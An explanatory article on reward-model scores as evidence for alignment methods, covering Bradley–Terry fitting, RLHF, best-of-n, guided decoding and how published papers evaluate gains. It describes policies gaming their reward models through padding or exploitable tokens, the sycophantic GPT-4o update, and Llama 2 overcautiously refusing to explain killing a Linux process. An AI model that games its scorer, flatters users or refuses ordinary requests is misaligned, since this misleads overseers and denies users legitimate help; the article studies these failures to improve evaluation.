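# Reward-model scores as evidence that alignment methods work

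## What a reward-model score is and how it becomes a reported result

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers of chatbots, summarisers and image generators use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good output, and paying people to judge every output of a long training run would cost too much. Instead, people judge a sample of outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. The developers then adjust the model that produces the outputs, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, until its outputs score higher.

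AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want. After using a new method to raise a reward model's score, they can grade the results with the same reward model, cheaply and on thousands of prompts. Many alignment papers report their progress this way. The value of these scores as evidence depends on how often the gain persists, and how much of it, when the results are graded by a measure the method did not optimise.

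### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players, with people choosing between video clips a second or two long. They asked people to compare clips rather than give them numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some domains.

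To turn choices into scores, researchers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring item has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

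The network itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject. Training adjusts it to minimise, over all the comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made. If the chosen response already scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the two tie it is 0.69, and if the chosen response scores 2 points lower it is 2.13. Training therefore works hardest on pairs in the wrong order and barely touches pairs that already sit far apart in the right one.

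A reward model never fits human choices perfectly. One reward model discussed below matched the human choice on 74.58% of validation comparisons. Some of the mismatches come from errors by the reward model and some from inconsistency among the people who made the choices.

### No fixed zero, and a unit that does not travel

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, states that the scores are not identifiable without a further constraint. Christiano and colleagues called the position of their rewards "underdetermined" and rescaled them to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

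For language models, the zero point of the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences. Adding 5 points to every answer to a cooking question and subtracting 3 from every answer to a tax question would not change a reward model's training loss. So a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise states that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

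One point on one reward model is a different quantity from one point on another. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring response, but those odds describe a particular group of labellers. The more often the labellers agree, the further apart the fitted scores are for the same responses. Modelling choices also change the scale. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the gap that best fits a given level of agreement. Many developers also rescale the scores afterwards.

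### Three ways to push the score up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy's weights. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, over many rounds. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of responses y drawn from the policy π. The second is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures (in nats) how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting policy π₀. The divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π, so it is zero when nothing has changed and large when π favours text that π₀ would almost never have produced. The objective includes the penalty because the reward model learned from fairly ordinary responses and may be wrong about strange ones.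 Lambert describes this penalty as still the most popular restraint in RLHF in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution, π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Doubling both β and every score leaves the policy unchanged, so the unit of the score is arbitrary.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. (Some developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.) *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16.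 The win rate is the share of prompts on which the selected response outscores a single ordinary sample under the same reward model. It is at most n/(n + 1), with equality when no two responses tie.

The selected response loses only if the opponent scores higher than all n candidates. Since all n + 1 responses come from the same policy, this happens one time in n + 1. For n = 16, the win rate is therefore 16/17, or about 94%. The reward model doesn't have to be any good for this to hold, since a scorer that gave each text its own arbitrary fixed number would also produce a 94% win rate.

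Guided decoding brings the reward model in earlier, while the response is still incomplete. In the method of Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, the policy proposes its k most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the decoder picks the token with the highest value of

LM(token) + w · r(text so far + token),

where LM is the policy's own score for the token and w sets the weight of the reward. Then it repeats the step for the next token. An obvious worry is that the reward model learned from complete responses and now has to grade fragments. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, deal with this by training a separate scorer to predict, from a fragment, the reward that the finished response will get. Their scorer can adjust the odds of each token, or it can choose the best of several blocks of tokens, which comes close to best-of-n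 and reached the same reward with up to ten times fewer samples.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead cuts the text where the policy's prediction of the next token becomes uncertain, on the theory that a new unit of meaning starts there. The method keeps a segment if its score clears a threshold that rises as the text grows. It may still keep a segment that falls short, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the shortfall.

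Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They use the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's *implicit reward*, β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), in place of r. A separate reward model may still be involved if it labels the pairs, as it did when Mudgal and colleagues ran DPO as a baseline on pairs of newly generated responses.

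### From reward model to results table

A hypothetical team wants to test a new training method. They take a public set of comparisons, set some prompts aside for testing, and train a reward model, R, on the rest. R agrees with people on a respectable three quarters of the held-out comparisons. The team then trains the policy to raise its score under R, with a KL penalty weighted by β. They try five plausible values of β and keep the one that gives the highest average R on a validation set. Finally, they generate responses to the untouched test prompts, score them with R, and report the results in a table. The starting policy averages −0.4 and the new one averages 1.3, with the new policy scoring higher on 84% of prompts. In the abstract, the team reports better alignment with human preferences.

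The same reward model, R, was used to train the policy, choose the settings, and produce the reported result. The test prompts were new, but the policy had already been trained to score highly on R.

Published papers follow this outline. Khanov and colleagues chose w and k by average reward on validation data, then reported average reward on test prompts. They state openly that the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the responses. Their main result was a 19.56% rise in average reward. They also had GPT-4 compare the responses, which is a different kind of evidence because their method never optimised for GPT-4's verdicts. Mudgal and colleagues computed both average reward and win rate from the reward they were optimising.

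### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Testing on fresh prompts rules out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. If the policy had only learned high-scoring replies to the training prompts, its average R would have dropped on the test set. The imaginary team might go further and argue that, because they used fresh prompts, the gain cannot be an artefact.

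Overoptimisation is a different failure, in which the policy learns something general that raises the score without raising quality. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model. A habit of padding works on any prompt, so it raises the test score too. In a lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert points out that the proxy score really does improve, even on the validation set, and calls overoptimisation a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. Detecting it requires scoring the outputs with something other than the same reward model.

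The literature often blurs overoptimisation and overfitting. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and Kirk, 2025), for example, describes overoptimisation as models coming to "overfit to the reward function". This wording could easily mislead a reader into thinking that testing on held-out prompts is a sufficient safeguard.

The proxy score also does not reliably show when over-optimization starts. In simulations, researchers can treat the scores of a *gold* reward model as the truth, and this gold score often peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a baseline method that held the proxy score near a fixed threshold, yet the gold score kept changing.

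### Four outcomes, and how to compare them

An *independent scorer* is any evaluator that the method did not optimise against: a reward model held out for evaluation, another language model acting as judge, human raters, or an answer key. An independent scorer can still be wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks had looked good and users in A/B tests had preferred the new version, but expert testers had found that something felt off.

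When an independent scorer grades a reported gain, four things can happen. The examples use the imaginary paper's 84% win rate under R.

| Outcome | What the independent scorer finds | Example win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survives in full | A gain of about the same size | 84% |
| Shrinks | A smaller but real gain | 64% |
| Vanishes | No gain distinguishable from chance | 50% |
| Reverses | The new outputs are worse | 40% |

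Sorting a result into one of these rows requires a common scale, because raw scores from different scorers aren't directly comparable. Suppose the team's policy gained 1.7 points under R and 6 points under a judge that marks out of 100. The gains can be compared by dividing each by the standard deviation of that scorer's marks for the starting policy. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points for R and 12 for the judge, the gains are 1.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, so the improvement is almost two thirds smaller under the judge. The standard deviation should come from different responses to the same prompt, since the differences between prompts are partly arbitrary. If the starting and trained policies' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these gains correspond to win rates of 84% and 64%.

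Percentage gains in a raw reward-model score are misleading because the score's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 5.00 to 5.98 is a gain of 19.6%. Adding 10 points to every score would not change how the model ranks responses, but it would turn the same rise into a gain of 6.5%. *ARGS* reports a percentage of this kind, 19.56%.

Win rates don't depend on a score's zero point or unit, but they ignore the size of each win, so they can rank methods differently from average scores. For example, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, although earlier work had found it suboptimal for average reward. Some papers also count ties as successes. GPT-4 gave *ARGS* a win or a tie on 64.33% of prompts, but on that measure two equally good systems would each score above 50% if there were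 any ties.

Noise in the scorer also affects win rates. Suppose the new outputs are truly better on 84% of prompts, and a rater identifies the better response three times in four, whichever system produced it. The rater will report a win rate of 67%, even though the outputs are no worse. Random error of this sort moves win rates towards 50% but not past it, so a moderate drop towards 50% under a noisy scorer is weak evidence against a method, while a clear reversal needs another explanation.

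## What published papers report, and the case for reporting it

A team that has raised a reward model's score has to decide which evaluator's results to publish. Five papers on guided decoding and RLHF, from 2024 to 2026, show the range of choices.

ARGS (Khanov and colleagues) and Cascade Reward Sampling (Li and colleagues) both use a reward model to steer decoding. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) adds a step to such methods, exaggerating the scores of a reward model from Skywork, a developer of public reward models, before the decoder uses them. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train a policy for later use with best-of-n sampling and adapt the reward to that use. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, use no separate reward model. Their decoder compares a policy before and after DPO training and, among the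 reasonably likely next tokens, picks the one whose probability the training raised by the largest factor.

| Paper | What the method optimised | Main scorer | Independent scorers | Does the headline claim rest on the optimised score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues | A Llama-based reward model | The same reward model | GPT-4 | Partly: the abstract gives average reward and GPT-4's verdict |
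| Li and colleagues | A Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model | The same reward models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 | GPT-4, Claude 3, and each experiment's reward model applied to the other | No: it rests on speed and the two judges |
| *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* | Skywork reward models | The same reward models | GPT-4 | Largely |
| Balashankar and colleagues | A small PaLM-2 reward model | A larger PaLM-2 reward model trained on the same data | The larger reward model | No |
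| Berdoz and colleagues | The DPO policy's implicit reward | A reward model trained on more data | That reward model, GPT-4 and people | No |

In all five papers, the team used at least one scorer that its method had not optimised. But the papers were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is, and there seems to be no systematic audit that does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models exploit their scorers, but it sorts the cases by what the model exploits (surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge, the test environment), not by how papers grade their results.

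### How independent is the scorer?

A second scorer is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. From least to most independent, the scorers in use are the optimised reward model itself, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, a reward model trained on different comparisons, a general-purpose language model acting as judge, people, and an answer key. A more independent scorer is not necessarily more accurate, since a careless rater can be completely independent and still score badly.

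Gains can look enormous when measured by the reward model that a method optimises. With Mistral-7B as the policy, Cascade Reward Sampling raised the average score from 5.05 to 12.49, while ARGS reached 8.85. Li and colleagues set the target for the method's rising threshold slightly above ARGS's score "to ensure superior performance compared to baseline methods in terms of rewards", so a win on that measure was almost built into the design. The comparison with PPO (the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF) and DPO was also lopsided. For these, the team downloaded policies that other developers had published, and nothing suggests that those developers had trained them to score well on this reward model.

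Balashankar and colleagues optimised against one reward model, built on the small Google language model PaLM-2 S, and scored the results with another, built on the larger PaLM-2 M. They report best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher than the best rival method for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarisation, and win rates up to 5% higher for harmlessness when an attacker can pick the worst of several responses. They call the larger model's scores "true rewards", but acknowledge a gap between those scores and human preference. However, both reward models belong to the same family and learned from the same datasets. If the labellers favoured confident answers, both models would have learned to favour them too. Scoring with the larger model can reveal errors caused by the smaller one's size, but is unlikely to reveal errors in the labels.

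For four of their six datasets, Berdoz and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the full training split and a "picker" on a tenth of it. They trained the policy on the same tenth and used the picker to choose the winners for a best-of-2 baseline. On held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, the oracle matched the labels 70.2% of the time and the picker 62.4%. On another dataset, Argilla, the oracle matched 92.3% and the picker 82.5%. The oracle can therefore catch mistakes that the picker makes from having less training data. But the oracle's labels come from the same source, so it inherits any errors in them.

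Scoring outputs with a reward model that the method did not optimise is a harder test, and Li and colleagues ran one in an appendix by swapping the reward models between their Llama and Mistral experiments. The Mistral policy had gained 7.44 points under the reward model it optimised, but under the Llama-based one its score rose only from 6.05 to 6.14. By comparison, optimising the Llama-based reward model directly had raised a Llama policy's score by 2.50 points. More of the gain carried over in the reverse swap. The Llama policy's score rose from 1.58 to 3.89 under the Mistral-based reward model, although RAIN, a rival method in which the policy evaluates its own partial text, reached 4.50. ARGS did worst. Its Mistral outputs scored 3.80 points above the baseline under the reward model that guided them, but 4.00 points below it under the other.

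Reward models can share mistakes through their pretraining as well as their comparison data. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of overoptimisation, cites earlier findings that reward models with a common pretraining make correlated errors, and that reward models trained on the same comparisons still inherit different values from pretraining. It says these findings suggest that a policy could exploit the blind spots of a reward model with the same pretraining as the policy, but it does not test this. Two scorers trained on different labels but built on the same base model may therefore be less independent than they look.

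A general-purpose judge usually differs from the reward model in both respects. On the optimised score, Cascade Reward Sampling improved on the untreated Mistral policy by about twice as much as ARGS did. GPT-4 scored the untreated policy 7.05 out of ten, Cascade Reward Sampling 7.65 and ARGS 7.57, so the gains were 0.60 and 0.52. Under Claude 3 they were only 0.16 and 0.03. The paper's headline win-or-tie rate of over 90% does not hold against policies trained with PPO or DPO. Against PPO on the Llama model, Cascade Reward Sampling's rate was 64% under GPT-4 and 60% under Claude 3.

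Khanov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare ARGS with several other decoders on 300 prompts. The 64.33% of wins or ties mentioned earlier came against greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. ARGS won or tied 54.33% of comparisons with top-k sampling and 55.33% with nucleus sampling, two common ways of adding randomness. It therefore lost 45.67% of the comparisons with top-k sampling. If more than 8.66% of those comparisons were ties, ARGS lost more often than it won.

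Judges also resemble one another. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had several language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Gehrmann infers that the two models look for similar features. Approval from two such judges is therefore weaker evidence than two independent approvals. A judge can also favour the same features as a reward model. Li and colleagues found that longer responses tended to receive higher rewards, and they told GPT-4 to grade depth and level of detail, among other qualities, so length may have raised both the rewards and GPT-4's grades.

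Some teams add a judge to check whether a method is exploiting the reward model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) has GPT-4o score 100 examples from each of two benchmarks, to verify that its gains are not specific to the Skywork reward model used for the main results. *VC-Soup* (2026), on aligning one model with several values at once, points to a rival method with competitive reward scores but low GPT-4 win rates, and suggests that methods of that type may exploit quirks in the reward models. VC-Soup came out ahead under both the reward models and GPT-4, so its reward scores are more credible than the rival's.

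Human ratings are available for one version of Alignment-Aware Decoding, which uses a Llama model with three billion parameters trained on Skywork's comparison data. Forty people made 502 pairwise judgements. The table shows the share of comparisons that Alignment-Aware Decoding won according to the human raters, Skywork's reward model and GPT-4.

| Rival | Skywork reward model | GPT-4 | People |
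|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, greedy decoding | 74% | 77% | 71.7% |
| DPO policy, greedy decoding | 72% | 76% | 58.7% |
| DPO policy, best of 2 | 74% | 75% | 73.5% |
| Emulated fine-tuning, a related decoder | 68% | 73% | 70.8% |

The gain holds up about in full against three of the rivals but shrinks against greedy decoding from the DPO policy, the most obvious alternative. If the judgements were spread evenly, each human figure is based on about 125 of them and has a standard error of around four points, so 58.7% is about two standard errors above 50%. Skywork's reward model scored the best-of-2 responses above the DPO policy's greedy responses, 9.04 to 8.45, but people ranked them last of all five systems, below even the starting policy. This may be because the best-of-2 system was the only one that sampled at random.

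The scorers did not agree on every model. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on another dataset, Nectar, a reward model also trained on Nectar gave Alignment-Aware Decoding win rates of 93%, 84%, 70% and 58% against the same four rivals. GPT-4 gave it 52%, 44%, 48% and 44%, putting it close to even with two rivals and losing to the other two. Berdoz and colleagues nonetheless summarise GPT-4's results as showing that the method "consistently matches or outperforms baselines".

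Even human evaluators are not fully independent of a reward model trained on human judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that reward models are usually both trained and tested on human approval, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. A fluent but false answer that fools the labellers will probably fool the evaluators too. An answer key avoids this problem, but most of what people ask a chatbot has none. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes two multiple-choice tests with answer keys, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, among its benchmarks.

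### The case for reporting the optimised score

Suppose a team claims to have a better optimiser, meaning an algorithm that finds higher-scoring outputs for the same effort whatever reward model it is given. The right measure is then the score under that reward model. Similarly, someone with a new route-planning algorithm should report the length of its routes on the map, even if the map has errors. If the algorithm can't find short routes on the map, there is no point in testing it on the road. Using a different scorer would also confuse whether the optimiser works with whether the reward model is any good.

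Li and colleagues say they use the same reward model for guidance and scoring in order to measure alignment with that model's preferences, and that scores from other reward models may not be informative because their preferences differ slightly. Gehrmann makes a stronger case for this. A company's reward model often encodes the company's own policies on what to refuse and what counts as offensive, so another organisation's reward model may measure something else. This is a fair reason to be cautious about scoring with a different reward model, but it explains less convincingly why 7.44 points became 0.09, since both reward models in that experiment were supposed to represent the same thing, helpful and harmless answers.

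A fair test of an optimiser has to control for how far each method moves the policy. A small example in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* shows why. A user values one answer at 1 and another at 2, and the policy starts out strongly inclined towards the worse one. Optimising the honest values gives the user an average of 1.23. Telling the optimiser that the values are 0 and 3 gives the user 1.69. The exaggeration helps, but it does so by moving the policy further from where it started. With only two answers, keeping the honest values and cutting β, the weight of the KL penalty, to a third would produce exactly the same policy. (The full method chooses a separate threshold for each prompt, so it is more than a change of β.)

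Reward-against-KL curves are hard to improve on for comparing algorithms, because they distinguish a better method from one that scores higher only because its KL penalty is weaker. Balashankar and colleagues trained each policy at a range of values of β, the weight on that penalty, and plotted its win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy. If one method's curve lies above another's, it gets more reward at the same KL divergence, which weakening the penalty alone can't achieve.

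Their theory also shows that such a curve is little evidence of what people prefer when the optimised reward model does the scoring. They replace each raw score with its rank, the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the resulting policy's win rate and KL divergence depend on neither the reward model nor the starting policy. In the simplest case, with β at 0.1 and ordinary sampling, their formulas give a win rate of 90% at 1.3 nats however good or bad the reward model is. The win rate of best-of-n is likewise independent of the reward model's quality. This independence let the team search for good reward transformations on toy language models without using human preferences. It also makes it important that they plotted the trained policies' win rates under a different reward model.

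The most practical reason to report reward-model scores is cost. Balashankar and colleagues compared five training methods on three tasks at several penalty strengths, and having people grade every resulting policy would have been a large undertaking. They note that human annotation can be expensive, and that their larger reward model matched human labels on 76% to 78% of comparisons, while human raters on the same tasks often agree with one another less than 77% of the time. On an ordinary pair of responses, then, the reward model may be about as reliable as one more rater. The accuracy figure does not show whether it stays that reliable on responses that an optimiser has pushed towards high scores. Researchers could compromise by grading everything by machine and a small, well-chosen part of it by hand, along the lines of the 502 judgements behind Alignment-Aware Decoding.

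### Llama 2 and objective mismatch

Meta made a similar compromise on a much larger scale in 2023 with Llama 2, its openly released family of language models. It asked three annotators to rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that its reward models' scores rose with the ratings, which justified using the scores to choose between training runs quickly and cheaply. Because training was optimising those same scores, Meta also watched for drift with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. It reported no divergence between the two, and it had people evaluate the major versions. This is the strongest defence of using proxy scores for everyday decisions, because Meta checked that the scores were meaningful and checked again after optimisation.

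The chat model that came out of this process still behaved oddly. For example, it refused on moral grounds to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, cite the refusal as a sign of what they call objective mismatch. Training the reward model, training the policy and evaluating the result have different objectives, but engineers tend to assume that success in one carries over to the others. The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to plan. More accurate predictions do not always produce better plans in that setting either.

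Lambert and Calandra attribute the assumption that "as long as reward is increasing the model is improving" partly to the professional habits of reinforcement-learning engineers. The assumption is sound in a video game, because the game sets the score. In RLHF, another neural network assigns the reward, and in practice it agrees with held-out human choices only 60% to 75% of the time. They argue that teams make the problem worse by using extra computing power to find stable training runs in which the reward keeps rising. Their position paper illustrates reward and downstream performance diverging with a graph that does not plot measured data. The paper therefore shows that the link between the two needs evidence, but does not establish how often it breaks.

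Gehrmann suggests that the habit may have lasted because researchers on reward models and researchers on evaluation metrics hardly cite each other. Reward models score text automatically, and metrics researchers have spent decades studying how such scores go wrong. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in titles and abstracts. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, whereas almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work on rewards and reinforcement learning. Keyword matching is crude (any abstract containing the word "policy" counts towards the reward-model side), but smaller samples gave similar trends.

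Gehrmann wants the fields to share data, methods and tests but keep their tools separate, writing that "one cannot be used to replace the other". The argument rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a metric is excellent, somebody will be tempted to train on it, and it will then be a poor measure of the policy they trained. Skywork's reward models have already been used in both ways. Berdoz and colleagues used one as an oracle to grade outputs it had not helped produce, while *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* optimised two others and also graded with them. Whether a scorer is independent therefore depends on the method being graded.

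### When "better optimiser" becomes "better aligned"

The defence covers claims about optimisers, but authors can go beyond such claims within a page. Khanov and colleagues first write that a higher average reward indicates closer alignment with the attributes that the reward model represents, which is true by construction. In their results, they write that the same rise shows their method is "effective in aligning the generation towards more desirable outputs". That claim depends on whether people prefer the outputs that the reward model scores highly.

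Li and colleagues go further in an appendix where six systems answer whether to lease or buy a car. Their own system's answer scores highest, with 8.7 from the same reward model that guided it, and the runner-up, from ARGS, scores 8.2. They say the top score clearly demonstrates that their system's answer is "both useful and well-aligned with human preferences".

Sometimes a paper's notation obscures the difference between a reward-model score and a user's welfare. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* defines a function that represents the user's preferences, proves theorems about how to maximise the user's utility, and then uses a public reward model, Skywork, as that function in its experiments. The theorems hold for any function, but a reader who still thinks of the function as "utility" in the experiments will mistake a rise in Skywork's score for a rise in somebody's welfare.

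One way to tell the two kinds of claim apart is to suppose that the reward model were replaced by one that gives each text its own arbitrary, fixed score. "Our method reaches a higher score than PPO at the same KL divergence" could still be true, so it is a claim about an optimiser, and the optimised score is good evidence for it. "Our method gives people better answers" would lose all its support, so it needs an independent scorer. The 70% cut in decoding time that Li and colleagues report passes this test, but their verdict on the car answer does not.

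## Why the score that was optimised overstates the gain

Suppose a reward model's score equals a response's true quality plus a random error. A method that looks for high scores will find both good responses and responses whose error happens to be positive, and the reported gain will include that error. The gain will therefore be too large even if the reward model is right on average and the policy does nothing strange.

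### Selecting for luck

Write the proxy score as P = Q + Z, where Q is true quality and Z is the error. If Q and Z are independent and normally distributed, the average quality of responses that score p is

E[Q | P = p] = E[Q] + (p − E[Q] − E[Z]) · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)),

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. That share of the apparent gain is real, and the rest is luck.

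Let Q and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the average proxy score by 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Quality and error have equal variance, so the true gain is half of that, 1.25. The true gain is also half the proxy gain for an RLHF policy that reaches the exact solution given earlier, because that solution, like best-of-16, reweights responses only by their scores.

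Assuming equal variances is less harsh than it may sound, because a reward model this noisy would still put 75% of random pairs in the right order. A good reward model agrees with held-out human choices about that often, and those choices include labellers' mistakes.

If we add a held-out scorer whose error also has variance 1 and has a correlation of ρ with the proxy's error, the expected gain on that scorer is 1.25(1 + ρ). If ρ is 0, this equals the true gain, 1.25. In a 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant recommended optimising one proxy and then using a second, with an independent error, to estimate the true value. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because both scorers learned from the same labellers, the expected gain on the held-out scorer is 1.87, which is 50% more than the true gain. If ρ is 1, it is 2.50, the same as the proxy's.

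All these figures are in units of true quality. Comparing real scorers by standard deviations or win rates adds a bias in the opposite direction. The table gives each measure for best-of-16, with win rates against a single ordinary sample.

| Scorer | Gain in units of quality | Gain in the scorer's own standard deviations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised proxy | 2.50 | 1.77 | 94% |
| Held-out scorer, ρ = 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 85% |
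| Held-out scorer, ρ = 0 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 74% |
| True quality | 1.25 | 1.25 | 83% |

A held-out scorer with independent errors measures the gain correctly in units of quality, but it understates the gain on the two scales that people can use in practice, because noise widens the spread of its scores. Errors it shares with the optimised scorer raise its estimates. When the gain is measured in standard deviations, the two biases cancel at a ρ of about 0.41.

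Under this model, gains shrink but never reverse. Expected quality always rises with the proxy score, so the top-scoring response still has the highest expected quality. More generally, if the error is independent of quality, best-of-n cannot be worse on average than the starting policy, whatever the error's distribution. Good and bad responses are equally likely to have their scores inflated by error, so a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to score highest.

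### Errors with heavy tails

Independent errors can still eliminate a gain if very large ones are common enough. An error Z has a *heavy tail* if P(Z > z) falls more slowly than any exponential as z increases, meaning that e^(tz) · P(Z > z) grows without limit for every positive t. Errors that follow a power law have heavy tails, but normally distributed errors don't.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, optimising its score with a KL penalty may not improve true quality at all. Suppose the starting policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. If a new policy produces them once in a hundred responses and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is about 15 points higher, but its KL divergence from the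 starting policy is only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces scores above 100,000 once in ten thousand responses also gains about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. With rarer and more extreme scores, a policy can reach any average reward at almost no KL divergence. Nearly all of its responses are still ones the starting policy would have given, so if quality itself has a light tail, average quality barely changes.

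With light tails the trick fails, because extreme scores become rare so quickly that the KL cost of producing them keeps climbing.

Kwa and colleagues get a similar result without a KL penalty. If a method keeps only responses that score above a threshold, and the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality falls back to the starting policy's level as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. So true quality can rise and then fall even when the errors are independent of it, although it cannot end up below its starting level.

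The result about KL penalties shows that such policies exist, not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case quality might improve too. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The scores of 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. An automated search found no high-scoring strings worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible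 texts, but heavy tails do not seem to be the main problem with reward models of this kind.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. In simulations, the true score often falls instead. They attribute this to errors that are not independent of quality.

One of their examples shows how little a reward model's errors need to depend on response quality for the gain to vanish. The model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but its scores for middling responses are erratic, though correct on average. Under strong enough selection, the winners are nearly all middling responses whose scores are far too high by chance, and the gain vanishes. If the erratic scores fell on poor responses instead, the winners would be poor and the policy would end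 up worse than it started, even though the scores would still be correct on average at every level of quality.

### How a gain reverses

Researchers usually discuss these failures under Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the *regressional* form, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them, which they consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. In a chatbot, some answers would win because the reward model happened to overrate their phrasing.

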